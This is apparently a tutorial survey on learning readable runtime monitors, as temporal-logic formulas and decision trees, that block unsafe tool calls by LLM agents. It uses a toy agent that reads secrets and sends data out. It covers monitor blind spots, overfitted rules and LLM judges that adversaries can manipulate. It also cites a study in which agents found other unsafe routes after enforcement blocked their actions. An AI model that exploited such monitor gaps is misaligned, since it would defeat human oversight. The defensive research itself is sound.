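# Learning readable runtime monitors for AI agents from labelled episodes

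## What it means to learn a runtime monitor from episodes

A runtime monitor is a program that follows another system while it runs and raises an alarm or blocks the next action when the run looks unsafe. Here, that system is an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a file reader or an e-mail client, and reading the results.

Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that studies monitors, was developed for ordinary software as a lighter companion to model checking. Before a system runs, a model checker explores every behaviour that a description of the system allows. In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) explain that this often fails because the description is inaccessible or too complex to formalise, or because parts of the system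 are black boxes. An agent built on a language model has all of these problems, but a monitor avoids them because it needs only the stream of events.

Traditionally, a person defines what counts as a violation by writing a property in logic, and a tool compiles it into a monitor. In the learning approach, people collect past runs and label each one safe or unsafe, and a program searches for a monitor that separates the two groups. Some learners produce a monitor that a person can read, in the form of a temporal logic formula, a decision tree, a set of rules or a small state model.

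### Episodes, prefixes and labels

An *episode*, or trace, is the full record of the agent's actions, tool calls and observations in one run, in order. A *prefix* is the part of an episode seen so far. A *predicate* is a yes/no test on an event or a prefix, such as "this call deletes a file". A *label* is a reviewer's judgement that an episode is safe or unsafe. Reviewers can also label single steps, but this takes more work. A *monitor* maps each prefix to a *verdict*, which in the simplest case is either alarm or silence.

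In this example, an office agent's log contains four kinds of event: r (the agent reads a secret), a (it gets approval), s (it sends data out) and z (anything else). Its past runs are shown below.

| Episode | Status |
|---|---|
| r a s | safe |
| s r | safe |
| r | safe |
| r s | unsafe |
| r r s | unsafe |
| a r s | disputed |
| r z s | never appears in the data |

The dispute over "a r s" is reasonable. One reviewer holds that the approval covers whatever the agent sends afterwards, while another replies that nobody can approve sending a secret that the agent has not yet read. In "r z s", an agent reads a secret, does something unrelated and then sends data. This sequence is not unusual, but it happens to be missing from the episodes.

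Each label applies to a whole episode, but the monitor has to act on prefixes. Four of the five labelled episodes begin with r, and two of those four are safe. A learner that copied each episode's label onto all its prefixes would therefore train on the prefix "r" marked safe twice and unsafe twice. The label on "r r s" also doesn't show which step caused the harm. That step is easy to guess in an episode of three events, but harder in one of three hundred. The monitor can't wait for the episode to end, because by then the data has already leaked. A useful monitor evaluates the prefix with the *proposed* event appended, before the tool runs.

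Acting on prefixes also restricts which labels a monitor can match. If τ is an episode and τ≤k is its first k events, then M(τ≤k) = 1 means that monitor M raises an alarm on those events. The monitor fires on τ if M(τ≤k) = 1 for some k up to the length of τ. If it fires on τ, it fires on every longer episode that begins with τ, because alarms are final. If a reviewer accepts approval after the fact, and so labels "r s" unsafe and "r s a" safe, no monitor can match both labels. In the five labelled episodes above, no unsafe episode is the beginning of a safe one, so at least one monitor fits them all.

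The choice of predicates also limits what a monitor can detect. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system with a hidden error event that no monitor can detect, because the observer receives the same stream of routine events whether or not the error has occurred. The office agent would have the same problem if its log recorded file reads but not whether the file held a secret, because "r s" and "z s" would look identical. In another of Bollig's systems, every error eventually becomes detectable, but the delay has no upper limit. For an agent that sends data out, such an alarm could come too late to be useful.

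### Safety properties and monitorability

Logicians call a set of permitted traces a property. It is a *safety property* if every trace outside the set has a finite prefix with no continuation in the set. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) adopts this definition for runtime use, with "f never occurs" as an example. A property is a *co-safety property* if every trace in the set has a finite prefix whose continuations are all in the set, as with "eventually s".

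A reviewer may call an episode "unsafe" because it violates a requirement that is not a safety property in the technical sense. For example, the agent may have read a secret and never made the required entry in the audit log. No prefix settles that violation, because the agent could still make the entry in the next step. However, the episodes on which a monitor raises no alarm always form a safety property, because no later step can undo an alarm. Learning a monitor therefore means approximating the labels by a safety property, even where the reviewers were applying a different kind of requirement.

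Given a property, a monitor can report one of the following verdicts on a prefix:

- *violated*, if every continuation breaks the property;
- *satisfied*, if every continuation fulfils it;
- *undecided*, if some continuations break it and others fulfil it.

Bollig illustrates them with a system that produces routine events, then a single error or harmless signal, then only routine events. The property is that no error ever occurs. The monitor is undecided during the first routine events, then reports "violated" if an error occurs or "satisfied" if the harmless signal does. It can report "satisfied" only because it has a model of the system that rules out an error after the signal. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent, so for "the agent never leaks a secret", the monitor can only report a violation or remain undecided until the run ends.

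Some properties never produce a definite verdict. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018), Mascle, Neider and colleagues call a property monitorable if, roughly, every prefix has some finite continuation that leads to a definite verdict. They note that 44% of the formulas in an influential earlier experiment by Bauer and colleagues failed this test. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives the example "every request is acknowledged". No finite sequence of events can settle this property, because an acknowledgement can still arrive and so can another request that nobody answers.

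Mascle and colleagues respond with graded verdicts. Their example is a drone that must remain stable but wobbles for a few minutes at take-off. An ordinary monitor reports a violation and can never revise it, while theirs reports a partial violation and improves the verdict once the drone steadies. Under this scheme, every formula in the earlier experiment became monitorable. Users of the scheme must decide separately whether a partial violation should stop an agent.

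### The operators of LTLf

The usual language for such properties is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". LTL in its original form describes infinite traces, but an agent's trace ends when the agent finishes its task. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) argues that LTLf, the version for finite traces, is the natural choice for systems that run for an unbounded but finite number of steps. Each operator below forms a claim about the current event and what follows it. The last column gives a trace on which the claim is true at the first event.

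| Operator | Meaning | Tiny trace |
|---|---|---|
| next a (X a) | there is a next event, and it is a | r a |
| weak next a (X_w a) | if there is a next event, it is a | r |
| eventually s (F s) | s occurs now or later | z s |
| always not s (G ¬s) | no event from now to the end is s | r a |
| not s until a (¬s U a) | a occurs, and no s comes before it | r a s |
| a releases not s (a R ¬s) | no s occurs up to and including the first a; if a never comes, no s occurs at all | r |

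The two versions of "next" differ only at the last event, where the strong form is false and the weak form is true. "Until" and "release" differ similarly. On the trace "r", "not s until a" is false because the approval never came, while "a releases not s" is true. For traces of real numbers, such as speeds, signal temporal logic (STL) adds thresholds and time bounds to operators like these.

While the agent is still running, the episode may continue past the current prefix, so monitors for LTLf distinguish what holds now from what will hold whatever happens next. Winkler and colleagues call a formula permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated or permanently violated. For example, "not s until a" is currently violated after "r", because approval is still missing but may come. It is permanently satisfied after "r a" and permanently violated after "r s". The permanent states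 correspond to the verdicts "satisfied" and "violated", and both current states count as undecided. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) notes that the monitor can stop once the state is permanent. A safety property is never "currently violated", because any prefix that breaks it breaks it permanently.

Winkler and colleagues also write that every LTLf formula is monitorable, which seems to contradict the case of the unacknowledged request. They probably use "monitorable" in a weaker sense. Exactly one of the four states applies to any finite trace, so a monitor can always report one. But the state of "Every request is acknowledged" switches between currently satisfied and currently violated until the run ends, and never justifies an alarm.

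To find the permanent states, a monitor has to account for possible continuations as well as the record so far. Gianola and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a stream of concert tickets and bookmarks the cheapest one so far. Suppose the property is that the agent ends up with a particular 100-euro ticket. Once it bookmarks a cheaper ticket, the property is permanently violated, because the agent never goes back to a more expensive one. A monitor that only evaluated the prefix would keep reporting until the last event that the violation could still be reversed.

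There are two common ways to do this reasoning. One is to compile the formula in advance into a finite automaton, mark each state according to which final states it can still reach, and run the events through it. The other is progression, which rewrites the formula after each event into what remains to be checked. For "not s until a", the event r leaves the formula unchanged, a reduces it to true, and s reduces it to false. A satisfiability check then determines whether any continuation can still satisfy or violate the remaining formula.

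The computation required depends heavily on the size of the formula. Winkler and colleagues automatically extracted constraints from real business event logs, joined them into large formulas, and tested monitoring methods on 3,637 pairs of formula and trace, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair. The automaton method finished 2,621 pairs and progression finished 3,535. The result is relevant to learning because these formulas also came from data. A learner that keeps adding constraints can end up with a monitor that is too large to compile, which is a separate problem from being hard to read.

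### False alarms, misses and precision

Unsafe episodes are the positive class. The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe episodes on which the monitor fires. The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe episodes on which it does not fire in time, so an alarm after the data has gone out counts as a miss. Recall is one minus the miss rate. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, counting one alarm per episode.

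A monitor that fires at every s catches both unsafe episodes among the five labelled ones, so its miss rate is zero. It also fires on two of the three safe episodes, "r a s" and "s r", so its false alarm rate is two thirds and its precision is one half.

A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common unsafe episodes are, while its miss rate and false alarm rate do not. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes are unsafe, and a monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 90 unsafe episodes but also flags 495 safe ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe episodes, the same monitor would have a precision of about 95%.

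### Where monitors come from

The oldest way to get a monitor is to write it by hand. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for doing so. Each rule has a trigger (an event), a check (predicates that must all be true) and an enforcement (what the system does in response). In the paper's introductory rule, the system asks the user to confirm when the agent is about to make a bank transfer to someone who is not a family member. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the language model re-examine its plan. The software intercepts the agent before an action, after an observation and at the end of the task. In the office example, a rule could be triggered by s, check that the agent has read a secret and has no approval, and refer the decision to the user. Several such rules together form an OR of ANDs, which is also the form that many rule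 learners produce.

Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for a code-writing agent and tested them on 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Across the categories in their table, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. Of the 89 unflagged attempts, 58 were in two categories where the code turned out not to contain the flaw in question. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. Of the 333 flagged programs, 58 were then judged harmless on manual inspection. For a household robot, the rules cut the completion rate for hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, while the rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the predicates took a few milliseconds, while the runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

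These are strong results for a baseline, but Wang and colleagues developed the code rules from the benchmark's own risk descriptions and tested them on that same benchmark. The results show that an expert who knows the hazards can write rules for them, but not how such rules would perform against hazards that nobody listed.

A neural network or a second language model can judge the run instead. For example, ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate the consequences of tool calls and assess their risk. Such a judge can use the whole context, including text for which nobody has defined a predicate, and it needs no list of rules. But people then have no rule to inspect before deployment, and no formula from which to work out which prefixes will trigger the judge. Wang and colleagues object that such judges lack interpretability and can be manipulated by adversaries, though their experiments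 do not compare the two approaches.

Learning a readable monitor is an attempt to get the rules of the first approach without having to think of every one. Wang and colleagues partly did this by having OpenAI's o1 model write rules from background information, a few sample rules and, for two of the agents, a tenth of the risky scenarios. On the remaining scenarios, the rules for the code agent caught 87.26% of the risky cases. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the system files mentioned in the examples, missing similar ones. Another, meant to prevent harmful spills, was too broad and banned the robot from pouring anything, even onto houseplants.

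For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but it also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught, which is recall. The arithmetic suggests that the two names are swapped. There were 225 held-out risky scenarios, and 215 of 225 is 95.56%, whereas no whole number out of 225 gives 70.96%. A precision of 70.96% would fit 303 alarms, of which 215 were correct. If the names are swapped, the generated rules missed few risky scenarios, but nearly three in ten of their alarms were false, which doesn't match the abstract's description of the monitor.

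### Fit, error rates and safety

Showing that a monitor fits its data, that it rarely errs, and that the agent is safe takes separate evidence for each claim, though it is easy to infer the later claims from the earlier ones.

Fitting the labelled episodes is easy. A monitor that memorises "r s" and "r r s" and fires only on episodes that begin with one of them makes no error on the five labelled episodes, but it does not fire on "r z s". Another monitor, which fires at any s that follows a read with no approval in between, also makes no error on the five episodes, and it fires on "r z s". Since both monitors fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on the learner's preferences, such as a preference for short formulas.

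The claim that a monitor will have a low error rate on new episodes is probabilistic. Supporting it requires episodes that the learner did not use and an assumption that connects them to future episodes. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering past and future episodes would not change their joint probability. The claim also assumes that the labels are correct. If "a r s" is common in deployment and two reviewers label it differently, the same monitor can have a low miss rate by one reviewer's labels and a high one by the other's.

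Whether the agent is safe also depends on what happens after the alarm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, uses the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without violating the safety property. In one reviewed study of agents that handle transactions with tools, enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate was still below 5% in most settings because the agents found other unsafe routes. A low safe success rate doesn't necessarily mean frequent harm, because unfinished tasks lower it too, and Dantas and colleagues stress that the result comes from a single, unreplicated study. Theorems about enforcement establish which properties a monitor can impose by blocking or replacing actions, but they take the property as given, whereas a learned monitor has only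 its labelled episodes to get the property from.

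## Temporal formulas that separate safe from unsafe episodes

In the standard learning problem for temporal logic, a program receives a finite set of positive traces and a finite set of negative traces, and must find a formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. Most papers treat the acceptable traces as positive. Here the unsafe episodes are positive, so a learned formula describes unsafe episodes, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the formula is sure to be true however the episode continues. Negating the formula gives the matching rule for safe episodes.

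Separating safe from unsafe traces is easy if any formula will do. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) gives a construction that works whenever no trace carries both labels. For each pair of an unsafe and a safe trace, it builds a small formula for the first event at which they differ, using a chain of "next" operators to reach that event. It then joins these formulas with "and" and "or". The result only lists the differences between the recorded traces, and Neider and Gavran reject it as overfitting. Learners therefore look for the smallest formula that fits. Neider and Gavran measure size by the number of distinct subformulas, so a part that occurs twice counts once.

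### Three formulas for the office agent

The office agent has five labelled episodes, and at least three quite different formulas describe the unsafe ones. The sign ∧ stands for "and".

- X(r U s): from the second event on, the agent does nothing but read secrets until it sends data out.
- F(r ∧ X s): at some point the agent reads a secret and sends data out in the very next step.
- F(r ∧ (¬a U s)): the agent reads a secret and later sends data out, with no approval in between.

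| Episode | Status | X(r U s) | F(r ∧ X s) | F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r s | unsafe | true | true | true |
| r r s | unsafe | true | true | true |
| r a s | safe | false | false | false |
| s r | safe | false | false | false |
| r | safe | false | false | false |
| a r s | disputed | true | true | true |
| r z s | never appears in the data | false | false | true |

All three formulas are false on the episode "r a s". X(r U s) is false because the second event is an approval, which is neither a read nor a send. F(r ∧ X s) is false because the event after the only read is not a send. F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) is false because the approval comes before the send. All three formulas are also false on "s r" and "r", because nothing follows the read.

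Only F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) expresses the rule the reviewers had in mind, and only this formula catches "r z s". X(r U s) also ignores the first event, so it is wrongly true of "z s", in which the agent sends data without having read any secret.

The sizes are four subformulas for X(r U s), five for F(r ∧ X s) and seven for F(r ∧ (¬a U s)). Four is the minimum for these episodes, given the eight operators that Neider and Gavran use ("not", "and", "or", "implies", "next", "eventually", "always" and "until"). To see why, suppose a formula with at most three subformulas fits the data:

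- If it mentions only s or only z, it cannot tell "r r s" from "r a s". If it mentions only a, it cannot tell "r s" from "s r".
- If it mentions only r, it is on a short list of candidates, such as "eventually not r" and "r until not r". Going through the list by hand shows that each one misclassifies at least one episode.
- If it mentions two different events, it has room for only one operator. "And", "or" and "implies" would depend on the first event alone, which is r in both "r s" and "r a s". With "until", the only formula that is true of "r s" and false of "r a s" is r U s, but r U s is also true of "s r".

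Like X(r U s), the formula r ∧ (r U s) has size four and fits the episodes. It is true when an episode opens with one or more reads followed directly by a send. Neider and Gavran express no preference among the smallest formulas, so their program could return either.

### Finding a smallest formula with a SAT solver

A SAT solver is a program that receives a formula of ordinary Boolean logic and either finds values for its variables that make it true or proves that no such values exist. Neider and Gavran use one to decide whether any temporal formula with exactly n subformulas fits the data. They represent the unknown formula as n numbered nodes. Each node is an event name or an operator, and an operator's children always have lower numbers than the operator itself, so node n stands for the whole formula. There are three groups of Boolean variables:

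- x(i, λ) is true if node i carries the label λ, which is an event name or an operator;
- left(i, j) and right(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right child of node i;
- y(i, t, τ) is true if the subformula at node i holds at position t of trace τ.

The program then adds constraints on these variables:

1. *Structure.* Every node has exactly one label. Every node except node 1 has exactly one left child and one right child. Node 1 is an event name. The encoding ignores any child that a node does not need, such as the right child of "not".
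2. *Meaning.* If node i carries the label s, then y(i, t, τ) is true exactly when the event at position t is s. If node i is "not" with child j, then y(i, t, τ) is the opposite of y(j, t, τ). If node i is "next", it takes its child's value at position t + 1, and it is false at the last event. If node i is "until" with children j and k, then y(i, t, τ) is true exactly when y(k, t′, τ) is true at some position t′ ≥ t and y(j, ·, τ) is true at every position from t up to t′ − 1. The other operators work in the same way.
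3. *Labels.* At the first position, node n is true for every unsafe episode and false for every safe one.

The search starts at n = 1 and adds a node whenever the solver proves there is no solution. The first n with a solution gives a formula of minimal size, which the program reads off from the values of x, left and right. The search always ends, because it can go no further than the size of the overfitted formula described above, which is a solution.

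For the office agent, the solver finds no solution for n = 1, 2 or 3. At n = 4 there are 104 variables: 48 for labels, 12 for children and 44 for truth values (four nodes at each of the 11 events in the five episodes). One solution is X(r U s), which has the following truth values at successive positions of two episodes.

| Node | Label | Values on "r r s" | Values on "r a s" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
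| 2 | s | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 3 | U, with children 1 and 2 | 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 4 | X, with child 3 | 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

The first value of node 4 is 1 for the unsafe episode and 0 for the safe one, as the labels require.

Neider and Gavran wrote the encoding for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) adapts it to LTLf and adds weights, which let the solver leave some labels unmatched when labels are unreliable. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) still uses very similar variables, but to learn formulas in GR(1), a restricted class from which other tools build controllers automatically.

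Neider and Gavran's bound on the size of the encoding's constraints grows with the cube of a trace's length, so an episode of 300 events could need 27,000 times as much space as an episode of ten. They tested the method on 192 samples made from common formula patterns, with ten events per trace. The solver frequently ran out of time once the traces in a sample had more than about 2,000 events in total. Their second algorithm runs the solver on small subsets of the traces and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. In its default setting, it finished all 192 samples in 21 seconds on average, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those from the first method.

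A better encoding is unlikely to remove the difficulty. In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) note that LTLf learning is NP-complete even for restricted sets of operators, a result they credit to Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) and a 2023 paper by those two and Corto Mascle. A computer can quickly check whether a given formula fits the traces and stays below a size limit, but no known algorithm quickly finds such a formula in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out fast search on typical data or for formulas that are fairly small but not necessarily the smallest.

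### Faster search by combining small formulas

*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool, Scarlet, that does not guarantee a minimal formula. Scarlet first enumerates directed formulas, which list conditions in a fixed order, such as "p and q hold together, and at least two steps later p does not hold". It stores the positions at which each formula can end in each trace, so adding another condition takes little work. It also obtains formulas with "always" by swapping the two sets of traces and negating the results.

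Scarlet then combines the most promising formulas with "and" and "or". It scores each candidate by dividing the number of traces the formula classifies correctly by one plus the square root of the formula's size. Whenever Scarlet finds a formula that separates the traces, it stores that formula and keeps looking for a smaller one, so a user who stops the program early usually gets an answer. In one group of tests, Scarlet found the original formula in 0.7 seconds on average but was still searching for a smaller one when the time ran out.

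Bathie and colleagues' tool, Bolt, enumerates all LTLf formulas up to size eight, including those with "until". It stores each formula's truth value at every position of every trace as a row of bits, and when two formulas have identical rows, it keeps only one. If no formula separates the traces, Bolt searches for an "and"/"or" combination of the stored formulas that does. This generalises set cover, the problem of covering a set with as few of the given subsets as possible. Set cover is NP-complete, so Bolt keeps only the 100 best combinations of each size. If this search fails, Bolt splits the traces into smaller groups and solves each group separately.

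| Benchmark | Time limit per task | Tool | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 samples of 50 to 2,000 traces, 8 to 15 events each | 900 s | Neider and Gavran's SAT method | 171 |
| | | SySLite, an enumerative tool | 220 |
| | | Scarlet | 243 |
| 15,595 tasks with traces of 16, 32 or 64 events | 60 s | Scarlet | 11,468 |
| | | Bolt | 14,374 |
| 11,038 of these tasks, with traces of under 64 events | 60 s | Bolt | 10,259 |
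| | | a 2024 tool that runs on graphics processors | 10,948 |

On the tasks that each tool finished in the larger benchmark, Bolt took 2.05 seconds on average and Scarlet 4.21. On samples that Scarlet, SySLite and the SAT method all finished, Scarlet's formulas were only slightly larger, with an average size of 3.21 against 3.07 for the other two. Bolt's formulas were no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. However, more than half of the benchmark's 15,595 tasks belong to a single family, random conjunctions, on which Bolt and Scarlet both do well. On the family that Scarlet suits best, Bolt finished 1,082 of 1,800 tasks and Scarlet finished 1,304.

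In the 256-sample benchmark, a tool finished a sample only if its search ended within the time limit. Scarlet had also found a separating formula for each of the 13 samples on which it ran out of time. The counts in the table do not measure whether a tool found the formula from which the traces came. This matters for the office agent, whose intended rule is F(r ∧ (¬a U s)). Scarlet does not search for this rule because it has no "until", but it generates directed formulas such as F(r ∧ X s) early. Bolt has "until", but the two formulas have the same truth value at every position of the five labelled episodes. If its search reached the intended rule, Bolt would drop it as a duplicate and keep F(r ∧ X s), which is smaller. Adding "r z s" to the data would give the two formulas different truth values.

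### Small formulas and intended rules

Small formulas are preferable partly because people find them easier to check, as Neider and Gavran argue. There are also far fewer small formulas than large ones, so a small one is less likely to fit the data by accident. The experiments give some support to this. When Neider and Gavran ran the solver on small subsets of their samples, it often recovered the exact formula behind the whole sample.

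However, their samples consisted of random traces, which cover many combinations of events, whereas an agent's log contains what the agent habitually does. If the agent has so far always sent data immediately after reading a secret, then "immediately after" and "at any later time" fit the log equally well, and the preference for small formulas favours "immediately after". Even random traces can often be separated by a much smaller formula than the original when they are generated in the usual way, Raha and colleagues report, so they designed a new generator.

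Size also depends on arbitrary choices about how to count and which predicates to use. If we counted repeated parts each time they appear, r ∧ (r U s) would have size five and would no longer tie with X(r U s). If the log had a predicate for "sends data after an unapproved read", the intended rule would be "eventually" plus that predicate, which has size two. Small size is therefore evidence for a rule only to the extent that the predicates already divide events sensibly.

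Adding the missing episode is not enough. Suppose the reviewers label "r z s" unsafe. X(r U s) and F(r ∧ X s) no longer fit, but X(¬a U s) does. It has five subformulas, two fewer than the intended rule, and it raises a false alarm on "z s". If the reviewers then label "z s" safe, r ∧ (¬a U s), which has six subformulas, still fits all seven episodes. It misses "z r s" because it requires the secret to be read in the first step.

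*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents ATLAS, a tool that lets users set conditions on the learned formula's structure, such as "it must mention region R", and goals, such as "use these propositions as often as possible". ATLAS translates the conditions, goals and traces into a single optimisation problem for a solver.

Zhang and colleagues show why this is needed with two processes that must never be in a critical section of code at the same time. Given one acceptable trace, an ordinary learner may return "process 0 starts outside the critical section". This is true of every possible run, so more acceptable traces might not change the answer. Requiring the form "always φ" is not enough, because the learner can return "always eventually" followed by the same uninformative fact. When the user also requires φ to contain no temporal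 operators and as many references to the critical sections as possible, ATLAS returns the intended rule, "always, the processes are not both in the critical section".

This works well when the user already knows roughly what the rule looks like. For the office agent, a user might require the formula to mention approval. That excludes X(r U s) and F(r ∧ X s), but X(¬a U s) mentions approval and fits the five original episodes. A user who knew enough to exclude that formula too could probably write the rule by hand. Constraints seem most useful for encoding general knowledge, for example that the rule should not depend on an event's absolute position in the episode. This condition would exclude X(r U s), X(¬a U s) and r ∧ (¬a U s).

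### Active learning by distinguishing queries

A program can request labels that would settle the choice between formulas, instead of restricting the formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the program keeps a list of all formulas up to a given size that fit the labels so far. It picks one as its current hypothesis and searches for a trace on which this hypothesis and a rival from the list disagree. It then asks a person, called the teacher in the paper, to label the trace. The answer eliminates either the hypothesis or the rival, and often many other formulas too. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent and the program drops the rival without asking the teacher.

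To find a distinguishing trace, the program first tries short traces from a fixed pool. If none of them separates the two formulas, it applies progression to both side by side, one event at a time, until one is true of the finished trace and the other is false. The program tries shorter traces first, so the teacher sees a trace of the shortest possible length.

Suppose the hypothesis for the office agent is X(r U s) and the rival is F(r ∧ (¬a U s)). The two formulas agree on every one-event trace but disagree on "z s". A reviewer labels that trace safe, which eliminates X(r U s). The program next compares F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) with F(r ∧ X s). These agree on all traces of up to two events, and the only three-event trace on which they disagree is "r z s". The program therefore requests a label for "r z s", the episode that was missing from the data. The label "unsafe" eliminates F(r ∧ X s).

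Roy and Huang prove that the program ends with a formula equivalent to the target if the target is on the list and the program compares all rivals. The number of queries after the initial labels is at most the number of non-equivalent formulas minus one. They tested 36 target formulas, starting from ten labelled traces each, with lists of up to 5.1 million formulas. The program identified every target, with an average of 6.2 further queries when any sequence of events was allowed and 2.5 when only sequences that could occur in a given environment were allowed. The teacher can also give hints in plain language, such as "a delivery must follow every pickup", and correct hints reduced the number of queries by up to 16%.

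These results are encouraging because a reviewer could easily answer half a dozen questions. Incorrect hints did no lasting harm as long as the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. But the teacher in the experiments was a program that already had the target formula and labelled every trace correctly. The targets had at most seven nodes, the unrestricted traces used only three propositions, and the learner knew the target's size to within one node. Describing an agent's log could take dozens of predicates, and the number of candidate formulas rises steeply with each one. A reviewer may also find it hard to judge an artificial sequence such as "r z s" without the files, messages and instructions that a real episode would contain.

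The method also depends on there being one correct answer. The formula ¬a U (r ∧ (¬a U s)) describes runs in which the agent reads a secret and then sends data, with no approval either before the read or between the read and the send. It fits the five labelled episodes and has seven subformulas, the same number as F(r ∧ (¬a U s)), so size can't decide between them. The two formulas disagree on "a r s", so a thorough learner would eventually submit this episode to a reviewer, and the result would depend on which reviewer labelled it.

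All of these methods require labelled traces of both safe and unsafe episodes, but *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) addresses the case where only one kind is available.

### Checking the formula while the agent runs

A formula can classify complete episodes correctly and still be useless for stopping an agent. For example, X F s ∧ G ¬a is true when the agent sends data after the first step and never gets approval. It fits the five labelled episodes, is true of "r z s", and has seven subformulas, like the intended rule. But after "r s" its truth is still undecided, because a later approval would make it false, so a monitor could not raise a final alarm until the run was over.

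Raha, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic*, learn formulas while limiting their future-reach, which is how far ahead a monitor must look to decide whether a formula holds at a given moment. Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to operators, as in "the brake engages within three seconds". Their tool, TEAL, searches for the smallest formula that holds throughout every acceptable run, fails at some point in every unacceptable one, and has a future-reach within a limit set by the user. For some data and limits, no such formula exists.

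In their example, some simulated drives of an autonomous vehicle end in a collision and others do not. The smallest formula that separates them, "the brake engages within three seconds", has size two and a future-reach of three seconds. It applies at every moment, whether or not there is an obstacle. Another formula, "if an obstacle is too close, the brake engages within one second", has size five but a future-reach of only one second. It is also the more plausible safety rule, so a limit on future-reach happens to favour the better formula here. There is no reason to expect this in general, since a rule can be quick to check and still be wrong.

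For an agent that sends data out, the limit has to be stricter than one second. The monitor must judge the proposed send without seeing anything that comes after it. The formula F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) meets this requirement. Applying progression to it shows that the monitor only needs to remember whether the agent has read a secret since the last approval.

At the start, the formula left to check is F(r ∧ (¬a U s)). After a read, it becomes "F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) or (¬a U s)", because a send without approval would now complete the pattern. An approval makes ¬a U s false and returns the formula to its original form. A send makes ¬a U s true, which makes the whole formula true.

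| Proposed event | No unapproved read so far | Unapproved read pending |
|---|---|---|
| r | allow; a read is now pending | allow; no change |
| a | allow; no change | allow; nothing is pending any more |
| z | allow; no change | allow; no change |
| s | allow; no change | formula becomes true: block |

On "r z s", the monitor marks the read as unapproved, keeps the same state after the unrelated event, and raises the alarm at the proposed send. On "r a s", the approval clears that mark, so the monitor allows the send.

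The formula is false on the prefix "r z" and becomes true only when s is added. The monitor therefore has to check the prefix with the proposed s included before the tool runs, because checking the log afterwards would be too late. If the monitor blocks the send, the read remains pending, and the agent can still ask for approval and try again.

The same rule can also be written in terms of past events, so that a send is blocked if the agent has read a secret and no approval has come since the latest read. The original version of SySLite learns such formulas, which refer only to events up to the present. They suit an agent monitor because the current prefix and the proposed event always determine whether the formula is true.

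## Decision trees and signal formulas for numerical traces

The office agent's log contains only a few kinds of event, but many agents also produce numbers. A self-driving car records distances and speeds many times a second, and a software agent's log may record payments or the number of files deleted. An LTLf learner can use these numbers only after someone has turned them into yes/no predicates, choosing every threshold by hand. A learner for signal temporal logic (STL) can find the thresholds and time limits itself.

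### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The simplest STL formula compares a number with a threshold, such as d > 5, where d is the distance in metres to the car ahead. Temporal operators have a time window. G[0,4](d > 5) means the distance stays above 5 metres from second 0 to second 4, and F[0,4](d ≤ 5) means it is 5 metres or less at some moment in that window.

Suppose the minimum gap is 5 metres, and a car measures gaps of 12, 9, 6 and 8 metres. It satisfies "always d > 5", but at one point only 1 metre separated it from a violation. This margin is the formula's *robustness* on the trace. A car that measures 12, 8, 4 and 7 metres has a robustness of −1, because its worst reading is 1 metre below the minimum. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, list the rules for computing it:

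- For a comparison such as d > 5, robustness is the difference d − 5 at that moment.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of the two values.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in the time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is 1 metre, the formula still holds even if every measurement is off by less than 1 metre. Robustness is not a probability, and it depends on units. In a formula that combines distance and speed, "and" compares metres with metres per second, so learners usually need to rescale the signals first.

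### Growing a tree from temporal tests

A decision tree classifies a trace by applying a series of yes/no tests, each depending on the previous results, until it reaches a labelled leaf. *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees* (Bombara and Belta, 2021) uses a short STL formula as the test at each node. The basic tests apply "always" or "eventually" to a single comparison within a time window. A richer set nests the two operators, for example to test whether a signal at some point stays above a threshold for three seconds.

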